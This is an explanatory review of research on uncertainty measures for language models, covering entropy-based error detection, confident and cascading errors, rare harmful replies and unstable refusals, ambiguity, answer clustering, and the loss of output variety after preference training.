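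Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, started with questions that a model answered correctly every time, both when it sampled and when it took the most likely token at each step. They then put each question in one of two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, a weaker student named Bob answers a test that he only needs to pass, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

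*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defined knowledge more exactly and used more natural prompts. The researchers showed a model three worked examples, then collected six answers to each question, one by choosing the most likely token at each step and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counted as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference exactly, and as not knowing it if none did. The researchers excluded the questions in between, fewer than 6% of the total. By this test, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew about two thirds of the trivia answers and a third of the answers to real Google searches.

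Harmless changes to the prompt then caused errors on 4% to 14% of the questions that a model could answer correctly. Asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "Polar bear". When also asked to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

Six correct answers could be luck or a quirk of the prompt, so the researchers added a second check called steering. They averaged the model's internal activations over correct answers and over wrong ones, took the difference, and added it to the activations while the model answered. This adds no new facts, so it should mainly help where the model already contains the right answer. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions classified as known, compared with 5% to 7% on those classified as unknown. This gap supports the classification as a whole, but steering can't confirm any single case because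 it failed to correct most errors even on the known questions.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. Training can make a model's answers less varied without making them more accurate. Measured by semantic entropy, 11% of Mistral 7B's errors on trivia questions and 20% of its errors on search queries were high-certainty, compared with 23% and 31% for the version trained to follow instructions.

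Some of the answers labeled "high-certainty" were not very certain. Both studies used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and unless the separation is perfect, some wrong answers always fall on the certain side. For Mistral 7B in one setting of the earlier study, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5. The instruction-tuned version is stronger evidence of confident errors, because about a fifth of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more. The percentages also refer only to errors on questions the model knew. Multiplying the error rates for the most natural prompts by the high-certainty shares shows that models made high-certainty errors on between 0.3% and 5% of the questions they knew.

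Still, these errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. *HACK* compared the high-certainty errors that appeared under two groups of prompts and calculated what share of the combined set was common to both. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the average overlap on the search questions was between 13% and 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. Most of the high-certainty errors still appeared under only one group, so rewording a question would often change either the answer or the model's certainty, whereas resampling with the same wording could return the same wrong answer every time.

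### Reading the logits when every answer agrees

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, Semantic Energy, for the case where all the sampled answers have the same meaning. It uses the logits, the raw scores that go into softmax.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 15, the first gets a probability of 0.993 and the entropy is 0.04 nats. Logits of 5 and 0 give the same result. Earlier research on image classifiers and other networks found that the overall level tends to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and Ma and colleagues use it as a sign of whether an input is familiar to the model.

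The method treats the negative of a token's logit as its energy, by analogy with physics, where low energy means a stable state. When n sampled answers form a single cluster, the uncertainty score is

U = −(1/n) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t z_it

where T_i is the number of tokens in answer i and z_it is the logit of its token t. In the example above, the first token has an energy of −20 in one case and −5 in the other, so the second case counts as more uncertain.

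On questions with a single cluster, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since every score is zero. Semantic Energy raised this to between 0.59 and 0.67. Over all questions the gain was smaller, from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. Even with Semantic Energy, a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers on single-cluster questions would also have accepted 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

It is also unclear whether the logits make the difference, because the experiments used semantic entropy as the only baseline, and ordinary token probabilities also contain some information when all the answers agree. Pawar and colleagues combined the average token entropy of the samples with how much confidence varied between them. Among single-cluster questions, this score was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven question sets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers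 scored lower than the median right answer, so many mistakes were both unanimous and confident token by token.

The method also has a theoretical difficulty, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The usual training penalty depends on probabilities, so it doesn't directly determine the level of the logits. The logits behave like energies only because of side effects of how developers initialize and regularize a network. The method also needs raw logits, so people outside the laboratories can't use it on leading closed models.

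### Mistakes that build on earlier mistakes

In a long answer, an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. If a biography gives someone the wrong profession, the model may then invent employers and awards to match, and each new sentence can follow predictably from the last. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide to these later errors.

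The argument compares a model with a stronger one, which the paper calls an oracle, although it is only a larger language model and can be wrong too. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. The average squared disagreement, weighted by the model's probabilities, splits into two parts:

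E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias. Bias is the average disagreement, which equals the average surprisal of the model's tokens under the oracle minus the model's entropy. The second part, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens.

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.95 and token B 0.05. The oracle might assign the same probabilities, or it might give B a probability close to zero.

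| | Oracle agrees | Oracle nearly excludes B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Oracle's probabilities | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.9999, 0.0001 |
| Model's entropy (nats) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.07 |
| Risk | 0 | 1.86 |

Entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's probabilities. The bias is small even in the second case, since the model usually picks A. But one time in twenty it picks a token that the stronger model would almost never produce, and the rest of the answer has to continue from that token.

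Chakrabarti's claim that no component of risk can be read from the model alone is slightly too strong. Expanding the variance gives one term, the variance of log p_M, that the model's own probabilities determine. But the other terms depend on the oracle, so the conclusion that entropy can't reveal the risk still holds.

Chakrabarti had open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. Entropy, bias and risk all rose sharply at the first unsupported claim. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the rise in entropy halved within one token, while the rise in risk, measured as a standard deviation, took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported one in the smallest of these models, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

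Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on fabrications than on the first fabrication in a run. Follow-on fabrications were also almost four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858), so the detector's signal was weaker for most of the errors.

That drop may come from how the test measured entropy rather than from risk. For each claim, the test took 25 fresh answers to the original prompt and classified each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Semantic entropy was the entropy over these three categories. If none of the fresh answers mentions an invented award, all 25 fall into the "neither" category and the entropy is zero. Follow-on claims may well appear in only one version of the answer, and a low score would then reflect their absence from the other answers. The 2024 method for biographies partly avoids this problem because it involves asking the model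 new questions about each claim.

Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. On one set of prompts, the fitted error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's error rate rose more in relative terms but was still far lower at the end. The study has a single author and covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning mode off. The semantic entropy test covered only models of up to 8 billion. No human checked a sample of Claude's verdicts.

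### Rare harmful replies

Entropy is an average weighted by probability, so a very unlikely outcome hardly affects it, even if that outcome is very harmful. If a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999 and complies with probability 0.001, the entropy over those two outcomes is about 0.008 nats. Yet a million such requests would produce around a thousand harmful replies. A model that complied with probability 0.999 and refused with probability 0.001 would have the same entropy.

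Estimating entropy from a few samples makes this worse. Ten samples miss an outcome with a 5% probability more often than not, and miss one with a 0.1% probability about 99% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the 0.1% outcome at least once.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attempt to get around the models' safety training, and collected 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. The table compares the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply in these samples with the share that did so when the model gave a single reply made from the most likely tokens.

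| | Single most likely reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those mistakes alone would mark 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful reply. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that the judge's mistakes were much rarer than this, at least on that model's replies, but some of the lowest estimated probabilities could still result from them.

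Taking 10,000 samples per request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by giving each harmful reply a weight:

weight = p_original(reply) / p_unsafe(reply)

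If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Fifty such replies in 500 samples would give an estimated probability of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It measures the probability of harm directly, which entropy can't do, but it requires a judge of harm and access to the model's internals.

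### Refusals that change from one sample to the next

Models refuse some harmful requests much less reliably than 999 times in a thousand. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label varied across the twenty replies for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, and across the five replies at a temperature of 1 for 13% to 24%.

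Part of this instability comes from the three-way labels and from the judge. When Larsen merged partial compliance with one of the other two labels, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to either 18% or 11%, depending on which label absorbed it. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. Many of the unstable requests concerned copyright, where it is less obvious what a model should refuse. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

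The study's stability score can be high even when the model gives harmful replies. The score is the share of replies with the most common label, and a request counts as stable if that share is at least 80%. A request therefore gets a perfect score if the model complies all twenty times. A request with sixteen refusals and four harmful replies also counts as stable, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, but someone who makes that request five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

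Instability and harm can also move in opposite directions. At a temperature of 1, labels generally changed most often, but full compliance was least common, occurring in 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may be less coherent and so less useful to someone seeking harmful help.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation for a given prompt, but rewording the prompt can still lead to an unsafe reply. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) repeated the same request five times at a temperature of zero. The safety label never changed, so by that test the entropy over safe and unsafe outcomes was zero, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording. The study then put each request in five different forms. The share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form was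 1.3 to 2.2 times as high as with the original wording alone.

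## When does high entropy not mean an error?

Some questions have more than one good answer. If you ask ten people to name a member of the Beatles, they will probably give several different names, all correct. A language model's answers can vary for the same reason, and the entropy of its outputs will then be high even though it has made no error.

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, which may have several right answers or several possible readings. More knowledge doesn't remove it, although a user can often clear up an ambiguous question by rewording it.

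Entropy can be the same whether most of a model's answers are wrong or all of them are right. The model in the earlier example gave four birth years for an obscure painter equally often, and at least three of them had to be wrong. Suppose we ask the same model to name one of the Beatles, and it replies John, Paul, George or Ringo equally often. Every reply is right, yet the semantic entropy is 1.39 nats for both questions.

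### Why success on clear questions doesn't carry over

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, split the total uncertainty about a question into these two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Here p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, with answers grouped by meaning. The left side, called cross-entropy, is the average surprise of the true answers under the model's probabilities. H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric part. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero when they match.

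If one of the painter's four years is right, p* puts all its probability on that year, so H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats. If the four Beatles are equally common answers, H(p*) is 1.39 nats and the divergence is zero.

Most tests of uncertainty measures use questions with a single right answer, and Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy has to be informative there. A spread-out distribution can't give a high probability to any answer, including the right one. With four possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 nat, for instance, no answer can have a probability above about 0.67, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.40 nats. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. But confident errors add a lot to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a model with a low average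 can't make many of them.

Both arguments fail when p* may be spread out, since a model's high entropy may then match it exactly. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no formula using only the model's answer distribution can separate the two sources. Whatever p is, p* might equal it, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. The formula gives the same result in both cases because p is the same. Taking more samples can't solve this, so a detector needs other information, such as the wording of the question.

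To test the theory on real questions, the researchers estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each right answer together with the question's keywords, and used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.1 nats. They estimated p* for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with one right answer. The table shows results for six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The scores work like AUROC, but they measure how well each method ranks questions by epistemic uncertainty.

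| | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures ranked the wrong way round, so that lower entropy went with more epistemic uncertainty.

But these scores don't measure errors in the everyday sense. Suppose a model answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" 98% of the time and with heat or fuel 1% of the time each. Every reply is right for someone who wants one component, and the semantic entropy is only 0.11 nats. Yet the epistemic uncertainty is 2.18 nats, because Wikipedia mentions heat and fuel at least as often as oxygen. The experiment shows that entropy is a poor guide to the distance between two distributions, but leaves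 open how well it separates right replies from wrong ones.

### Two opposite distortions

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, with 539 sets of three related questions written by GPT-5 and checked by people. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is the single-answer question with key details removed, so nobody could answer it without asking what it means. Only a request for clarification counted as a correct reply to these underspecified questions.

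The researchers ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the riskiest ones are discarded. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
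| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse in both harder settings. But the two entropy measures remained well above chance, so they still help find wrong replies when questions have several right answers.

The decline had opposite causes for the two kinds of question. When several answers were right, correct replies had higher uncertainty scores than correct replies to single-answer questions. If N answers are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 1/N, the surprise of any one is log N, which grows with the number of right answers. On underspecified questions, the scores were too low. The models almost never asked for clarification, but settled on one reading and often answered it consistently. Their uncertainty was lower than on clear questions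 they got wrong, so a threshold that catches ordinary errors would miss many of these replies.

An earlier comparison in *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the multi-answer questions that both studies adapted, fits this pattern. Moving from single-answer to multi-answer questions reduced AUROC much more on the MAQA dataset than on AmbigQA, where questions have several answers because their wording is unclear.

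*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation for the low scores. It distinguishes the readings that a question allows from those that a particular model can answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film will name Johansson every time, with an entropy of zero. A model that knows both and names each half the time has a higher entropy, 0.69 nats, even though it knows more. Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models could generally answer more of the valid readings, so entropy on questions like this one could rise as models improve.

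### Measuring readings instead of answers

One way to separate the two sources is to clarify the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a method that generates several clarified versions of a question and has the model answer each one. The aleatoric part is the entropy of all the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the answers to each version.

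If the model's answers become steady once the question names the film, the average entropy after clarification is zero and the subtraction leaves the full 0.69 nats. If the model still splits its answers, and in the same way for each film, the subtraction leaves zero and the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports the basic idea, reporting that clarification reduced uncertainty most on questions labelled as ambiguous and least on those labelled as knowledge gaps.

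*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) objects that a measure of ambiguity based on the model's answers still depends on what the model knows. A model that doesn't know the facts may make the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two clarifications differently when only their wording differs, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. In the paper's experiments, using a smaller model to answer the same clarifications lowered AUROC by up to 0.04 on AmbigQA.

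Their alternative measures the entropy of clarifications of the question instead of answers. A model writes the clarifications, a second call groups those with the same meaning, and each group's share goes into the entropy formula. If three of five clarifications of "When did The Office end?" concern the American series and two the British one, the entropy is 0.67 nats. An optional step estimates how likely each reading is, since most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably mean the American bill.

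Nahum and colleagues tested this on trivia, questions about images, and requests for database queries. The new method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. The gain was largest for database queries, at about 0.05, and close to zero for trivia. The stronger argument for the new method is that it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. An AUROC of 0.633 still means that the method ranks a clear question as more ambiguous than an unclear one more than a third of the time.

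The method also doesn't help with the Beatles question, which has one reading and four right answers. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. The method also counts a question as ambiguous even when every reading leads to the same answer. In "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, but the difference may not matter to the person asking.

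CircleClar, a method by Tang and colleagues, prompts a model to list the plausible answers to a question, write a clarified question for each, and then answer each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. If no answers remain, the system declines to answer; if one remains, it gives that answer; if several remain, it asks the user what they meant. CircleClar chose the appropriate action more accurately than the alternatives in most settings, but a mistake the model makes consistently can also pass the check.

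### Detecting ambiguity from a model's internal activations

In medicine, a missing detail can make an answer dangerous. For example, the safe answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" depends on the patient. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets as vague ones, then tested how well different measures distinguished the two versions. Semantic entropy performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62 across four models. On one dataset, the mean token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.32, which means it was usually lower for the vague questions.

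A linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states from before it answered scored between 0.89 and 1.00. To simulate a system that asks for more detail, the researchers then replaced each vague question the classifier flagged with the original clear version, which raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

Both results would probably be worse in practice. Human exam writers produced most of the clear questions and a language model produced all the vague ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the model's rewriting style. The accuracy test contained only vague questions, assumed that users supply every missing detail, and didn't penalize unnecessary requests for clarification, so a system that asked every time would have done about as well.

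Naturally ambiguous questions are harder to spot. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to identify the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. Asking the model why it is uncertain isn't reliable either. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), models tended to attribute their uncertainty to ambiguity in the question and seldom to their own inability to answer it.

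Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used predicted ambiguity to improve error detection. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then weighted their predictions by the probability that the question was ambiguous. With Qwen3 14B and semantic entropy, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. In a related version, the predicted chance of error for "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" dropped from 73.8% to 0.0%. Both 256 and 21 are valid answers, because the difficulty stops rising after level 21.

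Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers replaced the predicted probabilities with the true labels, the ratios were only 0.471 and 0.673. The researchers suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the ambiguity classifier may also have picked up other signs that an answer was wrong. The Pac-Man case suggests this, since the classifier gave that question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", a small difference for such a large correction.

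True labels did help greatly on a small set of disputed yes-or-no questions, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", where the ratio rose from 0.086 to 0.968. The scoring accepted both "yes" and "no" for these questions, so the model could be highly uncertain and still be marked correct.

Even datasets that researchers treat as unambiguous contain some ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous. But their accuracy figures imply that nearly half of the questions they scored were automatically labeled ambiguous, so the true share is uncertain.

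### One answer counted as two

High semantic entropy can also come from the grouping step. In the BSkyB example, strict entailment put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters. If ten answers split evenly between them, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats even though all ten are right.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common tools for comparing answers. They gave an entailment model 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalent, so entailment can create disagreement that isn't there. Numerical representations of whole sentences can instead hide real disagreement. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer,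 the similarity between the two versions was still 0.91.

To fix this, they trained a small model to compare answers to the same question. Each training example contains two correct answers and one wrong one, and training pulls the correct answers together and pushes the wrong one away. Using this model in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The model also takes less compute, because it processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair.

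The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is true when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it asks for a member of the Beatles, since "John" and "Ringo" are both correct and mean different things. Treating them as equivalent might help to detect errors, but the result would no longer measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

Dates show a deeper problem with any way of clustering answers. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "1 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other. Putting all three in one cluster hides the contradiction, while separating them counts a less detailed answer as a different one.

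### Words where the reasoning can branch

Token entropy can be high without an error when a model solves a problem step by step, because some words determine what kind of step comes next. For example, a model might start solving a quadratic equation by factoring or by using the standard formula. If it is equally likely to do either, token entropy at that point is at least 0.69 nats, but both methods lead to the same roots, so the entropy of the final answer can be zero.

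Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, looked for this pattern in mathematical solutions by Qwen2.5 7B. Words that connect or direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", had higher average entropy than other tokens. Other researchers call these words forking tokens. Entropy was also higher in sentences where the model checked its own work, identified by words such as "verify", and in unusual approaches that appeared after reinforcement learning but were rare in the original model. Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns in a second model that wrote code, and they used the finding to design an entropy-based bonus for training.

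A fork can still be linked to an error, since one branch may contain a mistake, and a model may start checking its work because something has gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect solutions had more entropy spikes than correct ones, which is compatible with this. Correct solutions had spikes too, so a single spike is weak evidence of an error, but an unusual number of them may be a warning.

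Forks are a particular problem for detectors that rely on the most uncertain token in an answer, as the Calibrated Entropy Score partly does. That token may well be the birth year in a one-sentence reply about a painter, but in a long chain of reasoning it may just be a fork such as "however".

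## Why do answers become less varied after preference training, and what does that do to uncertainty checks?

After pretraining alone, a language model gives many different answers to an open-ended request, but after preference training it tends to repeat one or a few of the many acceptable ones. For example, when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, one model trained with DPO often gave the doctor the same name. Researchers call this mode collapse, where the modes are the peaks of a probability distribution.

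Preference training is partly meant to make answers less varied. Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests every time and to stop giving bad answers. But the training can also remove good answers. The loss of variety can affect safety checks, because methods such as semantic entropy rely on a model's answers differing when it is uncertain.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the narrowing from the mathematics of preference training. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward r to people's choices between pairs of responses. If a share p of people prefer response A to response B, the fitted rewards satisfy

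log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

The next step is to find the model π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing this expression for A by the same expression for B, and replacing the difference in rewards using the first equation, gives

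π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained odds are the majority's odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the starting odds. DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the odds favor A by 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out giving A and B equally often, training raises those odds to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives A 98.3% of the time, and the entropy over the two responses falls from 0.69 to 0.09 nats. The table shows how often the trained model would give A for other majorities, again assuming it starts out giving both equally often.

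| People who prefer A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to give the highest-reward response every time. But the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the new model and the old one, minus the new model's entropy. The penalty's weight, β, therefore determines both how closely the model must follow its starting point and how strongly training rewards variety. A developer who lowers β to let training change the model's behavior also weakens the reward for variety.

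Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α. If the model starts out equally likely to give answers A and B, and a fraction p of preferences favor A, the odds of A after training are (p / (1 − p))^(1/α). When 60% favor A, the model gives A 88% of the time with α = 0.2 and 60% of the time with α = 1. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, because raising the temperature soon filled the text with non-words. It also helped on hard school mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts at each, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

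The derivation describes an optimum that real training may not reach. It also treats every disagreement between raters as a real difference in taste. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. If the minority choice is a mistake, amplifying the majority corrects it.

### Other explanations for the narrowing

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes a more general conclusion that GX-Chen and colleagues reached about KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They found that common choices of reward and penalty lead to an optimum with a single peak, or with most of the probability in a small region. This is true for either direction of the KL divergence, so the penalty alone doesn't preserve the variety of the starting model.

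The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen. If one good answer earns a reward 0.5 higher than another and β is 0.1, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, so an equally good answer that the model rarely gave before training remains rare.

Another explanation, from the paper that introduced the Verbalized Sampling prompting method, is that mode collapse comes partly from raters' typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues, raters tend to prefer responses to which a base model (one with no training after pretraining) already gives high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more judgments wouldn't remove this bias, because raters really do prefer familiar text.

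Suppose the bias adds a × log π_ref(y) to the reward of each response. The formula for the optimum then raises π_ref(y) to the power 1 + a/β. If a equals β, training squares the starting probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Three answers that every rater thought equally good, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, would end up at roughly 66%, 24% and 11%.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the goal of maximizing average reward. In a simplified model of training, they show that the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

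d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Consider two good answers with a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive, so the more common good answer pulls ahead of an equally good rival.

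Sinha and colleagues go too far in stating that this collapse happens with or without a KL penalty. At the optimum with the penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds relative to each other, and the researchers later describe the penalty as opposing the collapse. Their argument is more relevant to training with little or no penalty.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

These explanations all concern rewards and preferences, but developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses first, and those may be narrow too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests which stage reduces variety most by comparing 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

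They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. They converted each answer into an embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between pairs of answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
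|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through the same three training stages, but Think's answers lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Its fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model trained to imitate examples that are alike will give similar answers.

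The two figures for supervised fine-tuning aren't independent, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think. That version had lost 62% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's own fine-tuning reduced the loss to 38%. This suggests that broader data can restore some variety, but it doesn't show how much a base model would lose if trained directly on the Instruct data.

How much variety DPO removes also depends on the training before it. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left when DPO began. Although the two models lost variety at different stages, they ended up with about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but that raising the final level probably requires changing the training objective.

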